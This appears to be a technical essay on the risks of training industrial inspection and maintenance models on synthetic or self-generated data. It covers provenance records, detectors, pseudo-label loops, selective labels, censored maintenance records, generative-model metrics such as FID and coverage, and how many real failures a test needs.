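A provenance record shows where an example came from: the camera and time for a photograph, or the generator's version, source images and settings for a synthetic image. The plant should make this record when it creates the data, because it can be impossible to reconstruct later. The record should also name the verifier that accepted the example and the threshold it used, so that engineers can withdraw everything a faulty verifier let through.

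A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator builds into its output, for instance by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Watermarks can identify output only from generators that add them, and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few do. Cropping or blending an image may damage its watermark. If only the images of defects carry a watermark, a classifier has another trace it can learn instead of the defect.

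Detectors try to recognise generated data when there is neither record nor watermark. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen whole collections of text. They compute how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare word sequences falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance between these three numbers f and their average μ in text from before AI writing became common:

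s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where Σ describes how the numbers vary together in clean text.

In the first test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 small collections by mixing a few clean sentences with repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the collections well by their share of templates (a rank correlation of 0.930), but vocabulary alone did better (0.969). On text from four language models, the ROC-AUC for single documents was between 0.82 and 0.96 when the scoring models were unrelated to the generator. Each comparison used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents and two random seeds.

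The false-alarm rates are the most useful result for other fields. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents, the score flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, because the averages and the threshold both came from the same 15 reference documents. When the threshold was set using a separate 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every kind of text. However, all the "human" documents except the source code came from templates.

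Deleting suspicious text did not improve a model trained on the rest, because the contamination had done no measurable harm. Deleting more than the contaminated share removed facts the model was supposed to learn. The screening is also slow, taking roughly 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens without a graphics card. None of the generated text came from repeated training, so the experiments do not show whether the score can detect such a loop.

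SynthSentry does not apply to images or sensor signals, because all three of its measures require words. At most, a plant could use it on large collections of English maintenance reports. The general approach of measuring distance from a clean reference and setting the threshold on separate clean data could work with image or vibration features, but Myakala and colleagues did not test this. Detectors of AI-generated images are not an easy substitute, because the two that Nebioglu and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when only part of a picture was generated, as with an inserted defect.

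### Checks that do not depend on the generator

The table lists checks that bring in outside information. The inspection time assumes ten seconds per image.

| Check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from drawings and physics | An engineer's time to write them, then almost nothing per example | Misses faults without a rule |
| Inspector reviews images | Nearly three hours per 1,000 images | Poor for signals, may favour typical defects |
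| Microscope or dismantling, for real parts | Laboratory time, downtime, sometimes the part itself | Cannot test a generated example directly |
| Scoring model trained on other real data | Labelled examples that the generator never used, and computing time | Repeats the gaps in its own data |
| Verifier tried on real parts of each defect type | A few dozen real parts kept out of training | Few examples of rare types |

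Rules are the natural first step because a program can apply them to every example. For a bearing signal, it can check that the envelope spectrum has a peak at the frequency calculated from the bearing's geometry and shaft speed. If engineers base the limits on physics rather than on the few defects seen so far, the rules reject impossible examples without rejecting uncommon ones.

Testing the verifier on real parts reveals its selection bias. If it accepts 10 of 20 unusual but real pits, its true acceptance rate for such pits is probably between 27% and 73%, clearly below 95%. The rate for generated pits may differ, so an inspector should also check the rejected images. In the example with 1,000 images, the verifier rejects 95. Checking them takes about 16 minutes and could recover all 50 unusual defects.

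## Where factories and plants train models on their own outputs

A plant can set up a training loop without using a generative model. If a camera system labels this year's photographs and engineers train next year's model on those labels, the new model learns the old system's mistakes. The table lists this loop and three others.

| Loop | What returns to training | Real information that still enters | Results that apply |
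|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection model trained on its own labels | The previous model's labels | All photographs, plus any labels from inspectors | Errors can persist once most new labels come from the model; screening collapse |
| Defect generator refitted on accepted images | Generated images that passed a check | New photographs and the inspector's judgement | Pull towards the verifier's idea of a defect, loss of variety, blurring |
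| Decisions that hide the outcome | Outcomes for the cases that the decisions left observable | True outcomes, but only for a selected group | Results on selective labels and censored records |
| Maintenance reports drafted by AI | Earlier assistants' wording and diagnoses | Measurements and technicians' corrections | Loss of rare cases in language models; collapse among several models |

### Labels from a deployed inspection model

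Suppose a camera inspects 1,000 parts, of which 15 have obvious defects and 5 have faint ones. The model catches every obvious defect, misses every faint one and raises no false alarms. Its true recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but its recall measured against its own labels is 15 out of 15, or 100%.

The 100% is meaningless because any model agrees perfectly with its own labels. If the next model also misses one of the obvious defects, its true recall falls to 70%, but it still scores 100% against its own labels. It scores 93% against its predecessor's labels, which reflects the new miss but none of the old ones.

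Training on these labels also makes the model more confident in its mistakes. *Self-Supervised Learning from Semantically Imprecise Data* (2021) describes how a score of 0.73 for one class becomes a label of 1.0, after which the model will probably be even more confident about the same image. According to *Source-Free Test-Time Adaptation For Online Surface-Defect Detection* (2024), industrial models are especially vulnerable to wrong pseudo-labels because defects cover few pixels and the models tend to be small. Its method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and skips an update when the copy's reliability score is too low. This limits how far the model can drift from the original, but the frozen copy never learned to detect the faint defects either.

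Developers train some inspection models on the models' own predictions. *TransMatch* (2025) trains a detector for surface defects in metal 3D printing over several rounds, adding only confident predictions to the next training set. In *Trimming the Risk* (2024), Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues worked with the Montreal company Sycodal to study inspection systems for prints on popsicle sticks and for glass bottles. They warn that training on self-generated labels can silently degrade a model, and they filter the labels twice, removing predictions with low confidence and images that differ too much from the original training images.

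Abbassi and colleagues report that less than 9% of the wrong labels survived both filters, and that performance on production images improved by up to 14% without loss on the original validation data. The 9% is a share of the wrong labels, not of the new training set. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, at most four of them get through, and the new set's error rate then depends on how many correct labels the filters discard. The confidence filter is designed to reject under-represented inputs, since the model is most often wrong about them. This keeps out bad labels, but the model then learns little about rare defects unless a person labels them.

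To find the faint defects, someone has to check parts that the model passed. If 0.5% of parts have a faint defect, a random audit of n parts finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.995^n, which reaches 95% at about 600 parts. (For this particular batch of 1,000, about 450 would be enough, because each part checked leaves fewer places for the five defects to hide.)

The particle physics laboratory CERN runs an audit of this kind. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a model that looks for scratches and dust on silicon sensors. An inspector reviews every image the model flags and 10% of those it passes, and the checked labels can be used for further training. The passed images are included partly because an inspector who saw only flagged ones would tend to approve them all.

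For 15 sensors, people labelled all 5,030 images. The model had missed 12 images with anomalies. Ten showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed new kinds of anomaly. The reported rates imply that it had found 460 others. A 10% audit would reveal only 1.2 of the 12 misses on average, and would have a 28% chance of revealing none. Calculating recall from 460 detections and 1.2 misses would give 99.7%. Engineers have to count each miss in the audit ten times, because it represents about ten in production. This gives the correct recall of 97.5% on average.

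All the images in this loop are real, so their variety does not shrink as it does with generated images. The five faint defects are still in the archive, labeled "good", and an inspector can correct the labels at any time. Until then, the most relevant result is the threshold of one half that Amin and colleagues found for labels from a previous classifier.

### When wrong labels remove useful inputs

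Suppose faint defects show up only under a low-angle lamp. If the model's labels never mark them, the images from that lamp will seem unrelated to defects, and an engineer who keeps only the most informative inputs will drop those images. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies this problem. Developers with thousands of possible inputs often rank them by how strongly each one is related to the label and train the final model on the top D. Screening collapse occurs when labels from earlier models cause this step to discard inputs that real labels would have kept.

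The theory assumes p normally distributed inputs, of which s affect the outcome linearly. Each generation's labelling model learns from r examples labelled by its predecessor, and r is smaller than p. Many models then fit the examples perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this model retains on average only a fraction r/p of the original signal, so after g generations the fraction is

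(r/p)^g.

With 1,000 vibration features and 500 examples per generation, about 3% of the original signal is left after five generations. The useful features still rank highest on average, but any single ranking depends increasingly on random noise. Without added noise in the generated labels, the selection eventually becomes completely random. If three features are useful, the chance that a selection of 50 includes all three is then about 1 in 8,500.

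Later training cannot repair this, because the final model never receives the missing inputs. If inputs are correlated, the average ranking can reverse, and a larger sample then makes the wrong selection more certain.

Zhang and Chen compare two countermeasures. If a fixed share of the labels used for ranking stays real, the average gap between useful and useless inputs settles at that share of its original size. With 10% real labels, the remaining gap may be too small to detect in a limited sample. With accumulation, the gap in the uncorrelated case settles at r/p of its original size, and the growing sample makes it easier to detect. But the labelling model's information about the true signal comes from the first batch of real data, so accumulation does not always recover the right inputs.

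The test used 71 measurements of bacterial riboflavin production with 4,088 gene-expression variables, and split the data 100 times. With all three ranking methods, repeated pseudo-labelling changed which variables were selected and increased the error on real labels, even when the final model was trained on real labels. Keeping half of the labels real reduced the damage, and accumulation gave the lowest error when the final model also learned from recursive labels.

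None of this was industrial data. The shrinkage in the theory also disappears when there are at least as many examples as inputs, so this mechanism poses little risk to a plant with 20 sensors and thousands of labelled recordings. It is more plausible where engineers compute thousands of features from a few dozen recorded failures.

### Generators that learn from accepted images

When a plant retrains its defect generator on generated images that an inspector has accepted, the inspector's decisions add real information. But like any verifier's decisions, they also bias the generator towards the inspector's idea of a defect and can make unusual types of defect rarer in its output.

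If a detector replaces the inspector, the loop contains two models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. It assumes that all the models are meant to learn the same distribution, that they train in rounds on the latest output of the models that supply their data, and that each supplier provides at least a fixed share of that data. It counts a model as collapsed if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same number of real examples grows without limit.

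Suppose engineers train a generator once on real photographs, freeze it and train a detector on its images. The detector does not collapse, because the frozen generator is a stable source whose errors do not change. If the engineers then refit the generator on images from the detector's side of the system, the two models learn only from each other and both collapse. Any other model trained on their output also collapses, even if most of its data is real.

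In the simulations, this error ratio stayed below 5 over 50 rounds in a network of five models, one of them frozen. When a single added link let the frozen model learn from another model, the ratios rose above 10 within a few rounds, and the largest exceeded 80 by round 50. One of the five models received real data in both versions, but this did not protect it.

A similar test with image generators on handwritten digits and small photographs used 5,000 images per link. Relative to training on real images, the FID fell and then levelled off in the stable network but rose in the unstable one. These generators do not meet the proof's conditions, so the test suggests that the pattern holds more widely.

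Under this theory, plants can prevent collapse by giving the generator new photographs in every round, because both models then receive real information. The two models' errors may still be several times as large as those of models trained on real data.

### Decisions that hide the outcome

Acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a production line for printed circuit boards (PCBs) where operators label only the pins that automated optical inspection flags. If the inspection misses a defect, operators do not label it, so a later model cannot learn it from their labels.

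Adding another model can hide more outcomes. In a marketing case study, Siemens states that 40% of the boards at its Rastatt plant failed optical inspection and that 97.5% of these were false calls, meaning the boards were fine. Operators would therefore check 400 of every 1,000 boards to find 10 defective ones. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes a model that reduces this work by releasing likely false calls before they reach an operator. If the model releases a defective board, which engineers call a slip, no operator sees it. If the plant records all released boards as good, the model's outputs become training labels, as in the pseudo-label loop. If the plant leaves them out, the training set contains only boards the model did not release.

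Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines them as labels whose availability depends on an earlier decision and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on them can go as wrong as the model's parameters allow. Translated to inspection, their example has only good parts, 90% of them matte (x = −1) and 10% glossy (x = 1). The model estimates the probability that a part is good as

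1/(1 + e^(−θx)),

with θ between 0 and a limit B, and accepts a part if θx is at least zero. With labels for all parts, the best value is θ = 0. But a plant that starts with any positive θ accepts only glossy parts, learns that these are good, and raises θ to B. With B = 3, the model then gives matte parts a 5% chance of being good, although all of them are.

The parts never changed, so this is not drift. The example proves that there is no general guarantee, but it does not show how large the error usually is, because the model is artificially crude. Even the best θ gives every part only a 50% chance of being good.

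As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues set a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability of a good outcome for each rejected case, and train for the worst case between them. For a linear classifier, the result of one update differs from an update with all labels by at most

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where O is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, R is the largest size of an input, and γ measures how sharply the training penalty curves. The gap therefore shrinks if the plant rejects fewer parts or knows more about the rejected ones. In their lending experiments, the method did nearly as well as training with complete labels. A plant can often get the missing labels directly by having an inspector examine a random sample of rejected parts.

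### Replacing parts before they fail

Scheduled maintenance hides outcomes in a similar way, because machines replaced before they fail leave only censored records. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) points out that a plant that ignores these records may replace machines too often.

This error can grow each time the plant updates its replacement schedule. Suppose parts are equally likely to last any whole number of years from 1 to 10, an average of 5.5. A plant that replaces them after 5 years sees only the failures in years 1 to 5, which average 3 years. If it then replaces parts after 3 years, the new failures average 2 years, and the next schedule will be shorter still.

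*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* uses a form of survival analysis, the Kaplan–Meier method, that avoids this error. The method divides the failures at each age by the number of parts that reached that age, then uses the results to calculate the share that survives. In the example, it correctly finds that half of the parts survive 5 years. It can't estimate how many would survive 8 years, because the plant never lets a part run that long. To find out, the plant would have to run a few parts longer, where that is safe.

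How much information is lost when observation stops early depends on how the machine wears. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates the effect of observing only the first 60% of each machine's life. If wear accelerates with the third power of time, developers need 13 times as many machines to get the same information about the machine's condition, but if wear is exponential, 96% of the information remains. Predictions of when a machine will fail can worsen by more than these figures suggest.

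A correct warning can also look wrong in the data once technicians act on it. Suppose 80 of 100 machines with a certain vibration pattern would fail within a month, but the model raises an alarm and technicians replace the bearings in all 100. If the database records 100 cases of "no failure", the next model learns that the pattern is harmless and stops raising alarms, so machines start failing again. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between changing outcomes through predictions and learning from those outcomes.

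Comparing maintained machines with others does not solve this, because technicians may have given more care to the machines most likely to fail, as *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) notes. Assigning maintenance at random would remove the bias, but few plants could do that. Examining the removed bearings and recording their condition is more practical.

These decisions can affect rare cases in much the same way as tail loss, because the plant stops observing the cases it would need to correct its model. The theory of tail loss does not apply directly, though, since no model generates the outcomes.

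### Maintenance reports written by AI

Suppose an assistant drafts a report after each repair, a technician approves it, and the company later trains a new assistant on the approved reports. Sensor readings, spare-part records and technicians' corrections still add real information, but the diagnosis may come entirely from the first assistant, which will tend to favour common causes.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the technicians. Take one rare cause of bearing failure, such as stray electric currents. Assume that each new assistant recognises 80% of the share of cases that its training reports recorded correctly, and that technicians correct a share c of the cases it misses. In the long run, the share recorded correctly is

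c / (1 − 0.8(1 − c)).

If technicians correct half of the misses, 83% of the cases end up with the right diagnosis. If they correct one in ten, 36% do, and if they approve every draft, the cause eventually disappears from the reports. The 80% is an assumption, and a real assistant might do better by using the sensor readings.

The analysis of model networks suggests that if several plants or suppliers train on one another's reports, an assistant can pick up errors from a training loop at another company or site, even if its own plant checks every draft carefully. Plants could keep each draft with the final report to see how often technicians change the diagnosis. Developers could also give more weight to reports in which someone confirmed the cause by dismantling the bearing.

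### Telling a loop from ordinary drift

An inspection model can get worse simply because the plant has changed. Abbassi and colleagues list changes in lighting, blur and new kinds of defects as causes of drift, all of which can affect a model that never retrains. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) instead covers drift caused by a model's own predictions, as when a maintenance alarm prevents a failure.

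To separate drift from the effect of self-generated labels, engineers need a frozen copy of the first model and recent parts with inspectors' labels. Suppose the frozen model finds 90% of defects on the original parts and 70% on recent ones, a drop due to drift. The current model, retrained on its own labels, finds 80% on the recent parts, so retraining seems to have helped. But if an identical model trained on the same images with inspectors' labels finds 92%, the self-generated labels lowered the detection rate by 12 percentage points. If this gap grew over several generations, that would be evidence of recursive degradation.

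Researchers have measured such degradation in language models, image generators and the gene-expression data, all outside factories. The industrial studies here describe the risk, propose filters or, in CERN's case, count one model's misses. None reports a confirmed case of a plant's model deteriorating over generations because it learned from its own output. That is weak evidence of how often it happens, because a plant that measures recall against its own labels would see 100% throughout, and companies rarely publish their failures.

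Some systems already collect part of the necessary evidence. *VizInspect Pro* (2022), an inspection product, lets users label past images from the camera stream and retrain the model on them. The labels come from people, but users will mostly choose images where they have noticed an error, so the plant would still need random audits.

To confirm a case, investigators would need every model version with its training set, the source of each label, and the audit results with their sampling rate. Customer returns are especially useful if the company can trace each part to its original photograph. If returns with faint defects rise from one model version to the next while those photographs look no different from older ones, drift is an unlikely explanation. Engineers could then retrain each version with corrected labels and check whether it detects the faint defects again.

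## Testing models trained on synthetic data

A model scores perfectly when tested against labels it assigned itself, and it can score almost as well on synthetic test images from the generator that supplied its training images. Both tests leave out the cases the model never learned. To find those cases, developers need to test the model on real parts or machines whose condition has been checked independently.

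### Test data from the same generator

Suppose one in five smudges on a product is pale, but the generator produces only dark ones. A detector trained on its images finds 98% of dark smudges and 30% of pale ones, which is 84% of all real smudges. On a test set from the same generator it scores 98%, because that set contains no pale smudges. Adding more test images from the generator doesn't correct the error. With 10,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 97.7% to 98.3%, which is narrow but far above the real rate of 84%.

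Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured the effect using tabular data. They trained a generator on real records, split its output into a training set and a test set, and trained a small network on the training set. They then scored the network on real records, on the generator's own test set, and on test data from 19 other generators trained on the same real records.

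| Data set | Real test data | Same generator | 19 other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Census income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |

On the circles, a network that was no better than guessing on real data scored 0.819 on data from the generator that produced its training data. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that the network learns accidental patterns from the generator, and the synthetic test data contains the same patterns. The score was right for census income but 8 points too low for Covid-19, so a developer cannot correct it by subtracting a constant. The error can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Logistic regression was the best of seven methods on the real cancer records but ranked fourth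 on the generator's test data.

Testing on data from other generators gave results that were closer to the truth on average, because separately trained generators make different accidental errors. These tests cannot reveal a defect that was missing from the real records, because all 20 generators learned from those records.

When real test data are very scarce, there is a case for using synthetic data to supplement the real test result, though not to replace it. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) trains the generator on the real test set instead of the training set, then uses the synthetic data to make the performance estimate more stable for groups with few examples. It acknowledges that this adds no new information and that an imperfect generator can distort the result. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) develops a theory for the same situation, where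 the test set is small and fixed.

### Splitting the real data first

Developers should split the real data into training and test sets before anyone augments it, trains a generator on it or adjusts a simulator to it. They also have to keep related examples in the same set, or the model can score well by recognising individual items, as happened with the Case Western bearings. Which examples count as related depends on where the model will be used.

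| Intended use | How to split |
|---|---|
| New parts on the same line | All images of a part stay together |
| Other machines of the same type | All recordings of a machine stay together |
| Another plant | Whole sites stay together |
| Next year's production | Train on data before a cut-off date, test on later data |

Everything that shapes the synthetic data belongs on the training side, including defect outlines, clean backgrounds, prompts and the examples used to train a verifier. Güğül and colleagues kept their test images separate from the four scratches that their generator learned from. The photographs of good parts to which they added generated scratches also belong on the training side.

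The team uses a second set of real data, the development set, to choose the share of synthetic data and the alarm threshold, and doesn't use the test set until those choices are final. Suppose a team instead compares 20 versions of a detector on a test set of 50 defects, and each version has a true detection rate of 80%. If their misses were unrelated, the best version would typically score about 90% by luck. In practice the versions tend to miss the same defects, so the error is smaller, but the best score is still too high.

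### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it compares or counts | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | Averages and spreads of image features | Visual noise with the right averages and spreads |
| Coverage | Share of real examples with a generated one nearby | A defect that is missing from the real examples as well |
| Training on synthetic, testing on real data | Average performance in use | A rare type that the model no longer finds |
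| Recall for each defect type | Share of each known type that the model finds | An unusual form within a type |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | A model that gives every part the same probability |

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them until the means and covariances of their features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a second set of real photographs. The FID for the real photographs was high because the sample was small. In another of Chen's tests, two samples of the same kind of real images had an FID of about 24 with 2,000 images each and about 2 with 25,000. A developer therefore can't compare an FID based on 300 images of pits with one based on 3,000.

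FID also barely changes when a rare defect disappears. Suppose the defect makes up 1% of real images and differs from the rest by three standard deviations in one feature. Losing it adds about 0.003 to the FID, in squared standard deviations, while shifting every image by a harmless tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.010.

Chen proposes a different score, which combines six comparisons of how similar the images are within each set. The method shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" and recalculates the score to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. For the noise images, none of 499 shuffles gave a score as high as the original. The method can often show whether generated images vary too little, as in mode collapse, or too much, as in the diffusion loops that blur their data.

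Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced coverage and a companion measure, density, because FID does not separate realism from variety. Coverage draws a sphere around each real example that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and counts the share of spheres that contain a generated example. Density counts how many such spheres the generated examples fall into, so it rewards realism. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) tests refined versions of both by adding photographs of trucks to the real set only. The refined coverage fell as the trucks increased, while the refined density stayed stable because all the generated pictures still looked real. (The paper reports a reaction to trucks at 0.00125% of the real set, which would be a quarter of a picture in 20,000. It probably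 means 0.125%, or 25 pictures.)

If 2% of real defects are pale smudges and none is covered, overall coverage falls by only two percentage points, so developers should calculate coverage separately for each defect type. They should also check for copies, because a generator that merely reproduces its training photographs will seem very realistic. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) defines authenticity as the share of generated examples that the model did not copy.

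Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested twelve measures of realism and variety on artificial data with known differences. Every measure failed many of the checks. Coverage detected the loss of whole clusters, but all the measures of variety, including coverage, failed when one wide cluster replaced two narrow ones. None of the twelve passed when the data differed strongly in one dimension and matched in many others. A generated picture of a scratch that is perfect except for the scratch's edge could be such a case. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can help to rank generators but cannot show that one is good enough. Their data are much simpler than photographs, but a measure that fails on simple data is unlikely to be reliable on complicated data.

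Training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data comes closer to measuring what a plant needs to know. The results may not match how realistic the synthetic data looks. Wahyudi and colleagues placed synthetic defects mainly on the transport box instead of the background and matched their size to that of real defects. With this more careful placement and sizing, one method's ROC-AUC fell from at least 0.87 to 0.42, worse than guessing, because the defects were too small for it to learn from.

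An average over real test data can still hide the loss of a rare type, as a benchmark average can. Van Breugel and colleagues found that, for most small groups in the Covid-19 records, models trained on a single synthetic data set did worse than models trained on real data.

Counting missed defects by type shows which types a model trained on synthetic data detects poorly. *ISP-AD* (2025), a collection of images from industrial screen printing, reports that a detector trained only on synthetic defects missed six defects in one group, but missed one after training with real defects from that group.

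Calibration is separate from the ability to tell defective parts from good ones. If 1% of parts are defective, a model that gives every part a 1% probability of being defective is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them. Van Breugel and colleagues found that models trained on one synthetic data set were poorly calibrated and too confident in regions with few real examples.

### A rare class that survives without its typical members

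The number of examples of each type can look acceptable even while their quality declines. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) shows this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. The researchers used a mix of 80% T-shirts and 20% bags, and trained each generator on 128 unlabelled pictures. In the main example, 72 of these were fresh real pictures. The previous generator produced the other 56 from compressed codes to which the researchers had added random noise.

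A fixed classifier then identified the bags. Zhang and colleagues call a bag typical if its score is at least the median score of correctly recognised real bags. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its level in the real data. Without the noise, it fell to 82% of that level.

On average, the noise raised the share of bags among the 56 returned pictures from 21.8% to 24.0%, because some T-shirts now passed as bags, but it reduced the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8%. In ordinary tail loss, unusual examples disappear first, whereas here doubtful examples of the rare class replaced the clearest ones. A plant that augments generated pits before retraining its generator could have the same problem, and a fixed quota of pits would not prevent it. Comparing the full range of classifier scores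 for generated and real pits would be a better check than counting pits.

Zhang and colleagues also try to predict the risk before running the loop. They count a loop as failed if, after six rounds, the share of typical bags is less than half their share in the real data. Running hundreds of loops for every setting would take too long, so they separate chance in the data from the generator's behaviour.

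The chance part has an exact formula. The next training set contains m fresh pictures and s generated ones, of which u receive noise. If a fresh picture shows a bag with probability p, a clean generated one with probability q and a noisy one with probability q′, the number of bags is

K = Bin(m, p) + Bin(s − u, q) + Bin(u, q′),

where Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent draws. The same approach works for typical bags.

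To measure how the generator behaves, the researchers assemble training sets with different numbers of bags, train new generators on them for one generation, and record what each produces. They combine these results with the formula to calculate the probability of moving from any count of bags to any other in one round. They apply these probabilities for six rounds, then use the measured probability of failure at each final count to complete the forecast. They fix the forecasts before running the loops that test them.

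| Fresh pictures out of 128 | Noise | Loops that failed (95% interval) | Forecast | Forecast if generators copy their training shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% (32.6–53.3%) | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% (5.9–13.3%) | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% (24.8–45.9%) | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% (4.7–12.3%) | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The forecasts were off by 3.1 points on average, and the simple copying assumption by 10.8. However, a manager who accepts a risk of up to 20% would have made the correct decision in all four cases with either method.

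Developers would have to repeat the measurements whenever they change the loop. When Zhang and colleagues used generator responses measured without noise, they predicted a risk of 8.8% for the loop in which 35.4% failed. The method also assumes that generators respond similarly in every round. In tests on artificial two-dimensional data, nine of ten types of model had average errors between 2.6 and 5.7 points. The tenth, a diffusion model with the standard DDIM sampler, had an error of 16.4 points because outliers accumulated from round to round.

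The experiment with noise covers one pair of classes, one share of bags and two noise levels. In a related test without noise, the method needed 5,694 training runs to reach an average error of 4 points, and the pictures were far smaller than an inspection photograph. A plant with 50 photographs of defects could hardly establish what a typical defect looks like, so for now it can use the warning about class counts but not the forecast.

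### How many real failures a test needs

If a detector's true miss rate is q, it will find all 300 real defects in a test with probability (1 − q)^300. This falls to about 5% at q = 1%, so a detector that finds all 300 has a 95% upper bound on its miss rate of about 1%. After n cases without a miss, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30.

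Each miss raises the number of real defects a developer needs for the same bound:

| Misses in the test | Defects needed for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

If one part in a thousand is defective, collecting 300 defects takes about 300,000 parts. The bound applies only to the mix of defects in the test, so a type with 30 examples and no misses could still have a miss rate of 9.5%. The defects must also be independent, so ten photographs of each of 30 pits count as 30 cases.

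Synthetic copies do not tighten the bound. Suppose a developer makes 100 variants of each of the 300 defects and the detector finds all 30,000. The formula seems to give a bound of 0.01%. But if 0.5% of real defects are of a kind the detector cannot detect, there is a 22% chance that the 300 include none of that kind, in which case the variants include none either.

### Testing dangerous cases in simulation

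Engineers have good reason to test rare failures such as turbine overspeed in simulation, because waiting for 300 real cases is impractical. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe synthetic data as a probe that lets researchers change one condition while holding the others fixed. An engineer could, for example, gradually widen a simulated crack to find the width at which the detector first responds. Simulation can also help engineers decide where a limited number of real tests would be most useful. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many results from a cheap substitute system with a few from the real one to choose which scenarios to test next.

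A failure in simulation is a reason to investigate, but the absence of failures is reassuring only if the simulator predicts real outcomes. To measure that, engineers need paired tests, in which they run the same scenario in both. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such pairs to correct the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

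average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

If simulated and real results have a correlation of ρ, adding plentiful simulated runs with the best weighting reduces the variance of an estimate to about 1 − ρ² times what real tests alone would give. At ρ = 0.9, each real test paired with a simulated one is worth about five unpaired real tests, but at ρ = 0.5 it is worth only 1.3. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports a gain of this kind for self-driving cars. It estimates an average distance at intersections as precisely with 138 paired drives as with 807 real drives alone. The simulator reconstructed real scenes, and the correlation was above 0.9.

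This does not avoid the 1% bound. If none of the 300 real tests contains a miss, the pairs cannot show how well the simulator predicts misses. Even with some failures, the uncertainty can be large. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The example's error tolerance is two points, so these runs alone would not establish that the two rates agree closely enough.

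The paired tests also cover only conditions that are safe to try. For turbine overspeed, engineers can compare simulation and measurement at rising speeds within the permitted range, deliberately damage small rigs, and check records of past accidents. Beyond the tested speeds, the result depends on the simulator's physics, so the test report should state where the tested range ends.

### After deployment

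A drift alarm compares recent images or signals with those from the period when the model passed its tests. It needs no labels, so it can react within hours. The reference data has to be real, because a mix of real and synthetic images would differ from production images from the first day. The alarm detects only changes in the data, so it may go off after a harmless change of lamp and will miss a tighter customer specification, which changes the correct labels but not the images.

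The true outcome for a part is often not known until months after it is made. If half of all customer returns normally arrive within three months, six returns so far from a batch made three months ago suggest about twelve in total. Engineers should compare models using batches of the same age. Otherwise the newest model will look best because its parts have had the least time to fail.

Random audits of passed parts are faster but find few misses. Suppose one passed part in 5,000 is defective and inspectors check 500 a day. They will find about three defects a month. If the model's misses double, they will find about six, but even at the old rate, they would find six or more by chance in about one month a year. Targeted audits find misses sooner. Good targets are parts that scored just below the alarm threshold and defect types that the model learned mainly from synthetic examples. Targeted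 audits cannot measure the overall miss rate, so the plant needs random ones too.

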